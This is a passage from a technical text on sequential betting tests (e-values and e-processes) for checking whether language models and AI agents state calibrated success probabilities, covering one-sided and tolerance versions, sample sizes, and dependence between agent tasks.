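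The tester needs q for a new case before knowing its outcome. Henzi and colleagues fit the curve twice, once with the new case included as a success and once with it included as a failure. Write g₁ and g₀ for the two fitted values at the new p. Then

q = g₁ / (g₁ + 1 − g₀).

If the new case in the example has p = 0.8, the merged group of 21 cases has 16 successes in the first fit and 15 in the second. This gives g₁ = 0.762, g₀ = 0.714 and q = 0.727. A failure would multiply the capital by 1.36 and a success by 0.91.

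*Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) introduced fitting with both possible labels as a way to correct a classifier's scores. In betting, the method also keeps the tester from ever staking all its money on one outcome. The first fit always has at least one success in the group that contains the new case, so g₁ is above 0, and the second always has at least one failure in that group, so g₀ is below 1. The resulting q can therefore never be 0 or 1.

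For the first case, Henzi and colleagues set q = 0.5, which loses much of the capital on a success if the model states a high probability. At p = 0.95, a first success would cut the capital from 1 to 0.53, while a first failure would raise it to 10. A tester could instead start with q = p and keep the guarantee.

A non-decreasing curve can detect miscalibration even in a model whose success rate *falls* as its stated probability rises. The best non-decreasing fit to such a model is a flat line, which still differs from what the model stated. Henzi and colleagues prove that, for independent cases from one distribution, for every kind of miscalibration there is some non-decreasing curve with a positive growth rate. The proof relies on the cases being in random order. For outcomes in an unfavourable order, the closest result is in *Online Isotonic Regression* (2016), whose algorithm keeps the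 total squared error over T rounds within about T^(1/3) × (log T)^(2/3) of that of the best non-decreasing curve in hindsight. That bound does not transfer directly, because capital depends on logarithmic score, not squared error.

Anyone who takes this test from the literature has to be careful about which version it is. Henzi and colleagues describe three:

- **The ordered product** bets on the cases in the order in which they arrive and uses only earlier cases to choose q. This is the martingale from above. It allows stopping at any time and does not require independence.
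- **The symmetrised version** computes the product for every possible order of the cases and averages the results. For 20 cases there are already about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so it is mainly of theoretical interest.
- **The split version** draws a random part of the cases, usually half, fits the curve to them and bets on the rest. It repeats this several times and averages the results.

The symmetrised and split versions are valid for independent cases and a sample size fixed in advance. Both let a bet on an early case depend on later ones, which can reveal information about the early outcome when the cases are dependent. For example, an agent might state 50% for its first task, then 60% for the second if the first succeeded and 40% if it failed, with all of these probabilities correct. The agent is sequentially calibrated, but a bettor who sees the second probability knows whether the first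 task succeeded and can win every bet on it.

Henzi and colleagues used the split version in practice, and later descriptions follow it. For example, *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) presents their test as sample splitting plus isotonic regression. A team that implemented the test from that description and recomputed it daily on a growing log would have no guarantee against false alarms.

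The ordered product needs two fits per case, which takes little time for a few thousand cases. Its value depends on the order of the cases. A log of deployed tasks has a natural order, but a benchmark usually doesn't. Trying several orders and reporting the largest capital is not valid, so when there is no natural order, the tester should draw a random one before seeing any outcomes and keep to it.

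### Testing only for overconfidence, and ignoring small errors

The tests so far reject for errors in either direction. Often only overconfidence matters, for instance when a high stated probability lets an agent's work through without review. The null hypothesis is then that the true chance, given the past record, is at least p in every round. To test it, the tester only ever bets on failure, which means q ≤ p or, equivalently, λ ≥ 0. The expected factor is

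1 + λ(p − π),

which is at most 1 whenever π is at least p. The capital can shrink on average but not grow, so the guarantee survives. In the learning rule above, the only change is to replace q with p whenever q comes out larger. An underconfident model then costs the tester nothing but time.

To detect both kinds of error and tell which one occurred, a tester can keep two accounts, each starting with half the capital, and bet only on failures with the first and only on successes with the second. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* uses the same method under the name "hedged capital". If the first account reaches 20 on its own, the verdict is that the model is overconfident; if the second does, the verdict is that it is underconfident. The chance of any false verdict on a calibrated model is still at most 5%. In the example with 20 tasks and q = 0.8, starting with half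 the capital, seven failures bring the first account to only 13.8, and eight are needed to reject calibration.

A one-sided rejection shows that the true chance was below p in some rounds, but not that the model is overconfident on average. Because the null hypothesis covers every round, a model that is too confident one month and too cautious the next can correctly fail this test.

An exact null hypothesis has another drawback. No model that rounds its probabilities to the nearest five percentage points is exactly calibrated, so with enough outcomes a good test will reject all of them. Henzi and colleagues mention the same complaint about the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which critics call "too powerful" on large data sets because it rejects models that are good enough. The remedy is to put the tolerance into the null hypothesis. If overconfidence of up to ε is acceptable, the tester uses the factor

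1 + λ(p − ε − Y), with λ between 0 and 1/(1 − p + ε).

The bet's expected value is 1 + λ(p − ε − π), where π is the true chance. This is at most 1 whenever π is at least p − ε. In effect, the tester bets as if the model had stated p − ε. When p is no larger than ε, every possible true chance satisfies the null hypothesis, so the tester should skip the case.

Tolerance makes rejection harder. With p = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and q = 0.7, a success multiplies the capital by 0.7/0.85 = 0.82 and a failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.15 = 2. Seven failures in 20 tasks bring the capital to 10.3, compared with 83.4 in the exact test with the same q. Eight failures bring it to 24.9, which is enough to reject, and this rejection supports a stronger conclusion than the exact test's, that the model was overconfident by more than five points in at least some rounds.

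To tolerate errors of up to ε in either direction, the test uses the factor 1 + λ(p − Y) − ε|λ|. The last term grows with the stake and cancels any expected profit from errors smaller than ε. Clerico (2026) derives this form in *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses* as an example of a much more general result. The tester has to set ε according to what the user can tolerate, and before the outcomes arrive, because otherwise a tester who dislikes the verdict could choose an ε that reverses it.

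### Stated probabilities of 0% and 100%

After a stated 100%, the failure factor (1 − q)/(1 − p) has a zero in the denominator, so if the task fails, the capital becomes infinite and the test rejects at every level. A task with a stated 100% chance of success cannot fail if the statement is correct, so a ticket that pays an infinite amount for a failure is worth nothing under the null hypothesis. The tester can hold this ticket without risking any capital, because at p = 1 the stake λ has no upper limit and a success leaves the factor 1 + λ(p − Y) at exactly 1. A success after a stated 0% also makes the capital infinite.

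Henzi and colleagues set aside stated probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 as "special but uninteresting". That is reasonable for statistical models, which rarely output either value, but language models often do. At the error rate that Dai and Wang found for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a test that takes these probabilities literally would reject within the first few questions. It would show only that the model rounds up to certainty, not whether its other probabilities are calibrated.

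The tester can handle statements of 0% or 100% in three ways, each of which changes the null hypothesis. The first is to skip them, so that the test covers only the other statements. This works poorly for a model that says 100% most of the time. The second is to ask for a number from 1 to 99 in the prompt, which changes the model's answers and therefore what is being tested. The third is clipping, which means reading 100% as some lower number, such as 99% or 99.5%. If the model answers in whole percentages, 99.5% is a reasonable choice, because any chance above it rounds to 100%. Clipping is best combined with the one-sided test. The null hypothesis is then that a stated 100% means a chance of *at least* 99.5%, so a model that is always right when it says 100% does not count as miscalibrated.

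The clipping level can decide the result. If q = 0.8 and a stated 100% is treated as 99%, a single failure multiplies the capital by 0.2/0.01 = 20, which is enough to reject on its own. If it is treated as 95%, the factor is only 4. A tester who chose the level after seeing the outcomes could get either verdict, so the level belongs in the plan along with α and the rule for q. A bet that halves the odds is much less sensitive to the level. One failure multiplies the capital by 1.98 at 99% and by 1.99 at 99.5%, and rejection takes at least five failures in both cases.

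### Whether another kind of test could do better

A product of bets is one way to build an e-process, but it doesn't suit every problem. For example, when the null hypothesis is that the order of the data carries no information, no product of bets can grow, while other e-processes can. Another kind of e-process might therefore detect miscalibration sooner.

Tests of sequential calibration gain nothing from using e-processes other than products of one-round bets. This follows from a theorem Clerico proved in 2026 about null hypotheses that restrict the average of finitely many quantities in each round, given the past. Every e-process for such a null hypothesis is dominated by a product of one-round bets that are linear in those quantities, with stakes that depend only on the past. This means the product is at least as large after every round, for every possible sequence of data. A tester who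 switches to the product therefore never rejects later than with the original e-process.

To apply the theorem, suppose the model states whole percentages. For each possible value v, take the quantity that equals v − Y when the model states v, and 0 otherwise. Sequential calibration requires each of these quantities to average zero given the past record. There are 101 possible values, so there are finitely many restrictions. A linear bet on all of them is 1 plus the sum of each quantity times its own stake. Only the quantity for the stated value can differ from 0, so the bet reduces to the one from the start of this section, 1 + λ(p − Y), with a separate λ for each stated value. The one-sided and tolerance versions also fit the theorem, because it allows an average to lie in a range.

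The algebra above settles a single round with two outcomes. The hard part of Clerico's proof is showing that the dominating bets can be chosen round after round by a rule that depends on the past in a mathematically well-behaved way. The theorem covers only finitely many restrictions, so it leaves open the case of a forecaster who may state any number between 0 and 1. This gap does not matter for a model that states its probabilities as whole percentages.

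The theorem does not specify which stakes to use. Clerico shows that when the null hypothesis is exact calibration, no other method can improve on a product of these bets for every sequence of data. A rule that does better against one pattern of errors must do worse against another, so the tester has to choose q according to which errors seem most likely or most serious.

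## How many outcomes the test needs

How quickly the capital grows depends on how wrong the stated probabilities are. Suppose a model always states p and the true chance is π. A tester who bets q adds log(q/p) to the logarithm of the capital after a success and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) after a failure. The growth rate is the expected increase per outcome:

G(q) = π log(q/p) + (1 − π) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

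Logarithms here are natural. The derivative with respect to q is π/q − (1 − π)/(1 − q), which is zero at q = π, so the best bet uses the true chance. The growth rate is then

D(π, p) = π log(π/p) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − p)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when π = p. Henzi and colleagues treat the growth rate as the natural measure of an e-value's power, and *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) uses it under the name "e-power".

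The test rejects at level α once the logarithm of the capital rises from 0 to log(1/α), which is about 3.0 when α is 5%. If the logarithm grows by D per outcome, this takes roughly log(1/α)/D outcomes. The table gives this number for a tester who knows the true rate and bets on it.

| Stated probability | True rate | Divergence | Outcomes needed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.0021 | 1,425 |
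| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.0122 | 245 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.0444 | 67.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.0207 | 145 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.0703 | 43 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.0204 | 147 |
| 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.677 | 4.4 |

For small errors the divergence is close to (π − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so halving the error roughly quadruples the number of outcomes needed. The same error takes fewer outcomes to detect when the stated probability is near 0 or 1, because outcomes vary less there and the denominator is smaller. A ten-point error takes 147 outcomes at 60% but only about 68 at 90%.

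Two rows match measurements from earlier sections. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the questions where it stated 95%, so the test should need about 43 such statements. It stated 95% on 42% of its questions, so a tester who bets only on those statements needs about 100 questions. The last row matches Gemini 3 Pro's reviews of finished patches, where the mean stated probability was 77% and the agent solved 22% of the tasks. If every statement had been 77%, the test would have needed about five tasks. These figures are for independent outcomes, and several attempts at one task provide less information than the same number of separate tasks.

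Lowering the significance level α from 5% to 1% raises log(1/α) from 3.0 to 4.6, so the test needs only about 54% more outcomes.

### Why the real number is different

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, only a failure can push the capital over the threshold of 20, and a failure doubles it, so the test stops with a capital between 20 and 40. By Wald's identity, the expected logarithm of the final capital equals the growth rate times the expected number of outcomes. The expected number is therefore between 67.5 and 83, and is about 73. Half of the runs reach the threshold within a little over 50 outcomes, but 23% have not reached it after 100.

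The ratio in the table is a lower limit on that average for every test that keeps its false-alarm rate at α and is certain to eventually reject a false null hypothesis. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves this for independent data from one distribution. A test that may stop without rejecting can use fewer outcomes.

A tester can recover some of the overshoot. To reject at 5%, the tester needs a capital of only 20, so reaching 30 is no more useful. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, cap the capital at 1/α and use the excess to increase the other payouts until the bet is exactly fair again. Suppose the capital is 15, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8. The ordinary bet raises the capital to 30 after a failure and lowers it to 13.3 after a success. The improved bet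 raises it to 20 after a failure and lowers it to 14.4 after a success. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is the same as moving q closer to p, here from 0.8 to 0.867. The improved test never stops later than the original, but the tester has to fix α in advance.

### The price of not knowing the true rate

With any other q, the growth rate falls short of the best possible by the divergence between the true rate and the tester's guess:

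G(q) = D(π, p) − D(π, q).

For a model that states 90% and is right 80% of the time, the test needs about 68 outcomes when the bet uses the true rate, q = 0.8. It needs about 85 at q = 0.85 and 160 at q = 0.7. At q = 0.6 the e-value's growth rate is negative, because 0.6 is a worse forecast than the model's own 90%.

A tester who learns q from the record loses some capital growth at the start, while the estimate is poor. In a run of 100 outcomes with exactly 20 failures, a tester who knew the true rate ends with a capital of 85, and one who learns it using the tally rule with m = 10 ends with 12.9. If failures continue at one in five, the second tester's capital reaches 20 after about 111 outcomes instead of 68. Learning a single rate lowers the logarithm of the capital by an amount that grows like half the logarithm of the number of outcomes, which matters less as the test gets longer. But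 a tester who keeps a separate tally for each stated value has this loss once per value, which adds up for a model that uses two dozen of them.

The isotonic betting rule has a guarantee of this kind too. For the symmetrised version with n independent cases, Henzi and colleagues prove that the expected logarithm of the e-value is at least

nD* − C √n log n,

where D* is the growth rate of the best non-decreasing curve and C is a constant. The loss per case goes to zero, so the test eventually detects any miscalibration. Since they give no value for C, the theorem cannot be used to plan a sample.

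Agrawal and colleagues show that any test that must detect errors of every size needs at least on the order of (1/D) log log(1/D) outcomes for some sequence of errors shrinking to zero. The extra factor, log log(1/D), grows extremely slowly, so in practice 1/D matters far more.

### Against a test with a planned size

A tester who commits to looking at the data only once, after a fixed number of outcomes, has a better chance of detecting miscalibration at that number than one who uses a betting test. The next table uses the same model, which states 90% and is right 80% of the time, with independent outcomes. The middle column gives the chance that an exact one-sided test at 5%, planned for the number of outcomes in that row, rejects calibration. The last column gives the chance that a betting test with q = 0.8 has rejected by then.

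| Outcomes | Planned test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37% | 10% |
| 50 | 56% | 47% |
| 100 | 87% | 77% |

Each planned test fixes its number of outcomes in advance, whereas a single betting test can be followed as outcomes arrive. A tester who runs the betting test for at most 100 outcomes uses about 58 on average, while a test planned for 100 always uses all of them. The tester can also continue the betting test past 100, which the planned test does not allow.

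For a fixed log of 50 graded tasks with no prospect of more, a planned test is the better choice because it has more power. When each outcome takes an agent hours to produce, or a miscalibrated model does harm during the test, stopping at 58 outcomes instead of 100 may well justify losing ten percentage points of power.

High power and a high growth rate are different goals. Ramdas and Wang point out that any ordinary test at level α can be turned into an e-value that equals 1/α when the test rejects and 0 when it does not. This e-value has the same power as the original test, but its growth rate is minus infinity because a single failure to reject reduces the bettor's wealth to zero.

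### What simulations found

Henzi and colleagues compared their e-value test with the classical Hosmer–Lemeshow test on simulated data, using samples of 1,024 to 8,192 cases and 1,000 repetitions. When the forecasts were calibrated, the classical test with ten equally filled bins rejected calibration in 4.5% to 6.2% of the repetitions. The e-value test rejected it in 0% to 1%, well below its nominal level of 5%.

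When Henzi and colleagues made the forecasts miscalibrated, the e-value test also detected this less often than the classical test. They ran both tests once on a fixed sample, so sequential monitoring did not cause the difference. They used the split version of the e-value test, which uses only part of the data for betting. They also ran an "oracle" version that used the true probabilities as q. Its power was comparable to that of the classical test, so the loss came mainly from having to estimate q. With more than 2,000 cases, the practical version, which estimates q, reliably detected miscalibration that earlier researchers had described as slight.

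The classical test has more power, but its result can depend on the bins, as their application to credit card defaults in Taiwan shows. They checked several sets of forecasts on 6,000 card holders, using five binning methods with 5 to 20 bins each, which makes 80 versions of the classical test. For a plain logistic model, every version rejected calibration, and the e-value was 7 × 10²⁸. After they corrected the forecasts with isotonic regression, the p-values ranged from 0 to 0.91, and 24 of the 80 were below 0.05.

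The e-value for the same corrected forecasts was 20.04, just enough to reject. But the split version depends on random splits of the data, and even after averaging over 10,000 splits, Henzi and colleagues found that different random seeds gave values mostly between 16 and 27. Another seed could have reversed the decision, although the evidence would have been about equally strong. The ordered product avoids this problem when the cases have a natural order.

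Arnold and colleagues measured the power of e-value tests on forecasts of a whole distribution. They generated 360 outcomes at a time, gave the forecasts a wrong centre, a wrong spread or both, and repeated each setting 5,000 times. Compared with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether data follow a given distribution, their e-values were less sensitive to a wrong centre but more sensitive to a wrong spread. Overall the power was similar if the e-value test could reject at any point. When they counted only the e-value after all 360 outcomes, it rejected less often than the classical tests, so a tester who uses e-values but looks only at the end loses power for little benefit.

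### When the test does not reject

If the capital never reaches 20, the model may be calibrated, the test may have been too short, or the bets may have been designed to detect a different error from the one the model makes. In the 20-outcome row above, the betting test misses a ten-point error nine times out of ten.

Even an e-value near zero is weak support for calibration. Arnold and colleagues tested wind-speed forecasts for the German town of Schwerin over about five years. At the end of the period the e-value was close to zero, and a histogram of the whole period looked fine, but at the end of 2011 the e-value had been above 10⁷. The direction of the forecasts' bias then reversed, so bets fitted to the earlier bias lowered the e-value. Rejecting calibration in 2011 would still have been valid despite the later decline.

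Low capital is evidence against the alternative that the tester bet on. Suppose a model states 90% and succeeds 26 times in a row. A tester who bets q = 0.8 is left with 0.047. A tester who instead bet on the model's 90% against the claim that the true chance is at most 80% would have 21, enough to reject that claim at the 5% level. The model may still be overconfident, but not by ten points or more on every task.

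Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, rank models by testing each pair in both directions. If neither test rejects, they report the pair as "unresolved" rather than equal, which is a useful label for inconclusive results. Gemma-4-E4B-it and Qwen3.5-9B had the highest mean scores on a tool-use benchmark, but their order was still unresolved after 20 complete runs.

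### Reporting the size of the error

A confidence sequence is a range of plausible values that the tester updates after every outcome. With probability at least 95%, the range contains the true value at all times, so the tester may stop whenever the range is narrow enough. To build one for the cases where a model states 90%, the tester runs a separate betting test against every candidate success rate v from 0 to 1, betting as if the model had stated v. The range consists of the candidates against which the capital has stayed below 20. The true rate can drop out only if the test against it gives a false alarm, which happens with probability at most 5%.

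Suppose the tester splits the starting capital evenly over all values of q, and the true rate is the same in every case. If 80 of the first 100 statements of "90%" turn out right, the capital at that point rules out rates below 65% and above 91%. The tester cannot reject calibration yet, because 90% is still in the range of remaining rates. With 160 right out of 200, that range is 70% to 88%, and the tester can report that the model is overconfident at 90% by about 2 to 20 points. This is more useful than a rejection alone, because whoever deploys the model can compare the size of the error with what they are willing to accept.

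### Savings measured in model evaluation

Nobody appears to have measured how many outcomes a sequential calibration test saves on real language models. The closest evidence comes from 2026 work on sequential evaluation, which estimates accuracy or average scores.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, used data from 206 vision-language models on a public leaderboard. If a user accepts a margin of ±2.5 points on a model's score, their method stops after a fifth of the benchmark on average. When comparing two models, it usually saved at least 60% of the work if their scores differed by more than 2 points. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark, which is consistent with the required sample growing with the inverse square of the gap. The method uses Pocock's adjusted cutoffs, not e-values, so the user has to decide in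 advance how many times to check the results.

Arviv and colleagues also compared their sequential method with a fixed sample of 200 examples per dataset. The fixed sample separated 55% of 1,000 model pairs, and the sequential method separated 76%. They acknowledge that the fixed-size test is more powerful per example. The sequential method did better because it could keep collecting data on close pairs.

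*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to build a confidence sequence for a model's average error. It picks informative questions to evaluate and uses predictions from a cheaper source for the questions left unanswered. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated questions than the methods it was compared with. Gao and colleagues ranked ten models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and determined the order of 41 of the 45 pairs after two complete runs. The fastest other method with the same guarantee needed six runs, or 79,140 queries.

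These percentages have different baselines. Arviv and colleagues measure savings against running the full benchmark, while the other two compare their methods with other procedures. More elaborate rules for choosing questions also don't always help. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, choosing uniformly at random was competitive with such rules and sometimes did better.

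A calibration test may save more or less than this. Estimating a score to within 2.5 points takes a similar number of questions whether the model is good or mediocre, but the number a calibration test needs depends on how miscalibrated the model is. The test would need only a small fraction of a 100-task benchmark to detect overconfidence as large as the patch reviewer's in the last row of the first table, but all 100 tasks would be far too few to detect that a model's stated 90% is off by two points.

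## What the test requires in place of independence

The betting test requires sequential calibration instead of independence, which means that each stated probability must equal the chance of its outcome given the past record. This is the same as marginal calibration when the questions are unrelated, but stricter when an agent's tasks share tools, files or a network connection. An agent with such tasks can therefore succeed exactly as often as it says and still fail the test.

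### The step where independence matters

The proof that the capital is a martingale uses only one fact about the outcomes: given p and the past record, the expected value of Y is p. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) uses a similar betting game, in which a player called Reality can set the true chance in each round arbitrarily, even after seeing the forecasts. The paper's bounds on the difference between two forecasters' scores still hold.

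Marginal calibration guarantees only that the expected value of Y is p given p alone. Henzi and colleagues also assume that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, so earlier cases carry no information about the current one and adding the past record does not change the expected value. This assumption is stronger than necessary, because it is enough that the past record adds no information about Y once p is known.

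Independence is not enough if the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent always says 80% on independent tasks, but its chance of success is 90% on each of the first 100 and 70% on each of the next 100. The agent is marginally calibrated over the 200 tasks, but a tester who bets q = 0.9 has a capital of 39 after 90 successes in the first 100. Drawing the tasks at random from a large pool avoids this problem, as long as the tester cannot tell from the record which tasks are easy.

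Dependence can do much more damage. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), which uses bets to certify the reliability of multi-agent systems, gives an extreme example in which a single flip of a fair coin decides every task, so they all succeed or all fail. Each task has a 50% chance of success, so a constant statement of "50%" is correct for every task taken alone. If the tester's capital grows by half after each success, it reaches 25.6 after eight successes. This happens half the time, so the chance of a false alarm is 50% instead of 5%.

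### An agent whose tool outages persist

In a milder, more realistic example, an agent says "80%" before every task. Its tools sometimes fail, and an outage tends to last for several tasks. The agent's chance of success on the next task is therefore 90% after a success and only 40% after a failure.

The long-run success rate r must satisfy r = 0.9r + 0.4(1 − r), which gives r = 0.8. The agent is therefore marginally calibrated. A tester who knows the pattern and looks at the previous outcome can still win by betting according to the true chance of success on each task.

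| Previous task | True chance, and the tester's q | Factor after a success | Factor after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 1.125 | 0.5 |
| Failure | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3 |

After a success, the expected gain in the logarithm of the capital is 0.9 log 1.125 + 0.1 log 0.5, or 0.037. After a failure it is 0.4 log 0.5 + 0.6 log 3, or 0.382. Four tasks in five follow a success, so the average gain is

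0.8 × 0.037 + 0.2 × 0.382 = 0.106

nats per task (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). Dividing log 20 by this gives about 28 tasks to reject calibration at 5%. Jumps past 20 again add a few tasks to the average, especially during an outage, when each further failure triples the capital.

All of this evidence comes from the order of the outcomes. Suppose 40 of 50 tasks succeed, exactly the promised 80%. If the 10 failures come in four outages, with successes before and after each, the tester's capital ends at about 176. If the failures are all isolated, the capital falls to 0.00003, because the tester was betting on outages that did not occur.

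A one-sided test for overconfidence also rejects this agent. In this test, the tester can bet only on failure, so they bet only after a failed task, when the stated 80% is too high. The average gain is 0.076 nats per task, and at that rate rejection takes about 39 tasks.

It might seem that a tester could protect a marginally calibrated agent by ignoring the previous outcome. Suppose the tester bets q = 0.7 on every task, so a success multiplies the capital by 0.875 and a failure by 1.5. For two tasks in a row, the expected capital is

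1 + λ² × (covariance of the two outcomes).

Here λ is 0.625 and the covariance is 0.08, so the expected capital is 1.031, already above the limit of 1 for an e-value. The expected capital then keeps growing by about 8% per task. In a typical run the capital shrinks, but outages cluster the failures and occasionally produce runs with very high capital. If the agent keeps working indefinitely, the capital reaches 20 with a probability of about 30%. With the same bets on independent tasks, that probability would be at most 5%.

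Shuffling the log afterwards does not help this tester, because with a constant bet the final capital depends only on the number of failures, which is the same in every order.

Antonov and colleagues simulated a similar process, in which each forecast is right at the promised overall rate but each outcome depends on the one before. One tester saw the previous outcome and rejected calibration quickly for many combinations of overall rate and dependence. Another learned a single bet for all situations and usually either failed to reject within 1,460 rounds or rejected only near the end. Its results probably differ from those of the constant bet of 0.7 because a tester who learns from the outcomes soon bets very little when the promised rate holds up. Smaller bets make false alarms rarer, but marginal calibration still gives no guarantee against them.

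### A fault in the agent or an unfair demand

Whether rejecting the outage agent is fair depends on what the agent could have known.

If the agent keeps notes on earlier tasks, it could have said 90% after a success and 40% after a failure. Those statements would have been sequentially calibrated and more useful. For example, if the agent always says 80%, a user who delegates every task rated above 70% will delegate everything, including the one task in five that has a 40% chance of success. The tester's gain of 0.106 nats per task equals the agent's loss in logarithmic score from ignoring the previous outcome.

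Many agents, however, start each task with an empty context. Such an agent does not know whether the previous task failed, so 80% is the best probability it can give. Rejecting calibration then shows only that someone who saw the log could improve on the agent's probabilities, and is not evidence of how well the model judges its own abilities.

If an agent sees everything in the tester's past record, and its stated probability is correct given all that it sees, then that probability is also correct given the tester's record alone. Among the situations that look the same to the tester and in which the agent states 80%, each has an 80% chance of success, so their average is also 80%. An agent whose probabilities are correct given what it sees can therefore be sequentially miscalibrated only if the tester sees something the agent does not. For an agent without memory, this includes every earlier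 outcome.

When monitoring a deployed system, I would count the outage agent as miscalibrated.

The error harms people who rely on the agent's numbers, whatever caused it, and the operator can easily fix it by putting the latest outcome into the agent's prompt or correcting the number before anyone sees it. The same verdict would be unfair if the claim being tested were about the model's self-knowledge.

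An evaluator who wants to test self-knowledge can instead remove the dependence by resetting the tools between tasks, or weaken it by testing only every fifth task. The correlation between one outcome and the next, called the first-order autocorrelation, is 0.5 for the outage agent and falls to about 0.03 between tasks that are five apart. When this correlation is small, a tester who knows the pattern gains roughly half the square of the correlation per tested task. At 0.03 that is about 0.0005 nats, so rejecting the agent because of its outages would take around 6,000 tested tasks.

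Choe and Ramdas distinguish strong null hypotheses, which apply to every round, from weak ones, which apply only to the average over time. Sequential calibration is a strong null hypothesis, but the evaluator can also ask about the average gap between the stated probabilities and the true chances. The same kind of argument that Choe and Ramdas use for score differences gives a confidence sequence for this gap without assuming independence. With a standard bound tuned for 1,000 tasks, the interval after 1,000 tasks extends about 4.8 percentage points either side of the observed gap. It describes the chances during the run, so a run with unusually many outages will correctly show a lower average chance.

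### Choosing the past record

The verdict depends on the past record, so the tester must specify that record in the null hypothesis. For example, calibration given the agent's own past outcomes is a different claim from calibration given those outcomes and the tools' status page. Antonov and colleagues prove that enlarging the record makes the null hypothesis stricter. An agent that is calibrated given the larger record is also calibrated given the smaller one, but the converse may not hold. Evidence against calibration given a small record is therefore also evidence against calibration given any larger record that contains it.

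Antonov and colleagues mainly study testers who know less than the forecaster, such as a wholesaler who checks a retailer's demand forecasts without seeing the retailer's calendar of promotions. Such a tester may miss errors, while one who knows more than the agent may blame it for not using information it never had.

A smaller record also restricts when the tester may stop. Suppose a model says "50%" before every task and the outcomes are independent flips of a fair coin. The tester always bets q = 0.25, so a failure multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a success halves it. Now an operator finds a status page that reveals whether the next task will fail, and ends the test just before the first success. The expected capital at that moment is

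0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.125 × 1.5² + … = 2.

The capital is no longer an e-value, even though the bets were fair given the record of past outcomes, because the operator used information from outside that record to stop before every loss.

The rejection rule is still valid. The capital needs eight failures in a row to reach 20 before the first success, and the probability of that is 1 in 256. More generally, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 20, and the reason for stopping can't increase that chance. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) proves in general that a test that rejects at a fixed threshold remains valid when the stopping decision uses a larger record, but that the capital may no longer be an e-value.

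They demonstrate the problem by testing whether a series of coin flips is random. The test records only certain summaries of the flips, which do not reveal when the first run of five zeros occurs. When they stopped the test at that run, the e-value averaged 1.39 over 10,000 simulations. The null hypothesis was true in these simulations, so the average should have been at most 1.

Their remedy is an adjuster, a function that converts the highest capital so far into a smaller number that is valid under any stopping rule based on the larger record. In the simulation, the adjusted e-value averaged 0.60. The adjuster they recommend by default reduces the capital considerably. It turns a peak of 20 into 1.8, and a peak of about 950 is needed to get an adjusted value of 20.

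The adjuster is unnecessary if a tester reports only whether the capital reached 20. It matters when a tester reports the capital itself as a measure of evidence, or averages it with the capital of another tester who uses a different record. Even then, testers can avoid the adjuster by stating the null hypothesis for one record that contains everything any of them uses. If the model is calibrated given that full record, all their bets are fair with respect to it, and they can average their capital directly, but this null hypothesis is stricter.

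Whichever record the tester chooses, these conditions remain:

- **The bet comes before the outcome.** The model must state p, and the tester must choose q, without information about Y. A tester can break this condition by accident, for instance by betting on a topic's success rate computed from the whole log, which includes the task in question.
- **Every bet is settled in turn.** The outcome must arrive before the tester places the next bet. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* points out that the simple product loses its guarantee when forecasts look more than one period ahead.
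- **The decision to stop uses only the record.** The exception is a test whose only result is whether the capital reached the threshold.

### How much tasks depend on each other in practice

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that statisticians should treat a deployed model as a dependent process rather than a source of separate answers. Xie describes each interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback, all of which can influence later prompts. Users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback loops, and developers update the model. Many standard guarantees assume that the order of the interactions carries no information, which is hard to defend under these conditions.

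Xie proposes basing guarantees on the observable history, because a model's internal states are specific to that model and often inaccessible. A betting test fits this proposal well, since the history it uses can consist entirely of logged prompts, stated probabilities and outcomes. But the article is a position paper and does not measure how strong the dependence is.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the dependence between tasks in August 2026 and found very little. In 30,820 missions, small groups of agents handled retail and financial tasks such as applying refund rules or checking names against a watchlist. For 19 combinations of agent and experimental condition, they calculated the autocorrelation of failures in the order the missions ran. The largest first-order value was 0.055, about a ninth of the outage agent's.

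They also calculated the design effect, the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance of a measured success rate. The largest was 1.15, at which confidence intervals that assume independence are about 7% too narrow. Many were below 1. The outage agent has a design effect of 3, so 300 of its tasks give an estimate of its long-run success rate only as precise as 100 independent tasks would.

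With an autocorrelation of 0.055, a tester who knew the pattern would gain about 0.0015 nats per task and need around 2,000 tasks to reject a model because of the autocorrelation alone. The 0.055 may be partly due to chance, since it is the largest of 19 values, and independent outcomes in a condition with 717 missions would typically produce autocorrelations of around 0.04, positive or negative.

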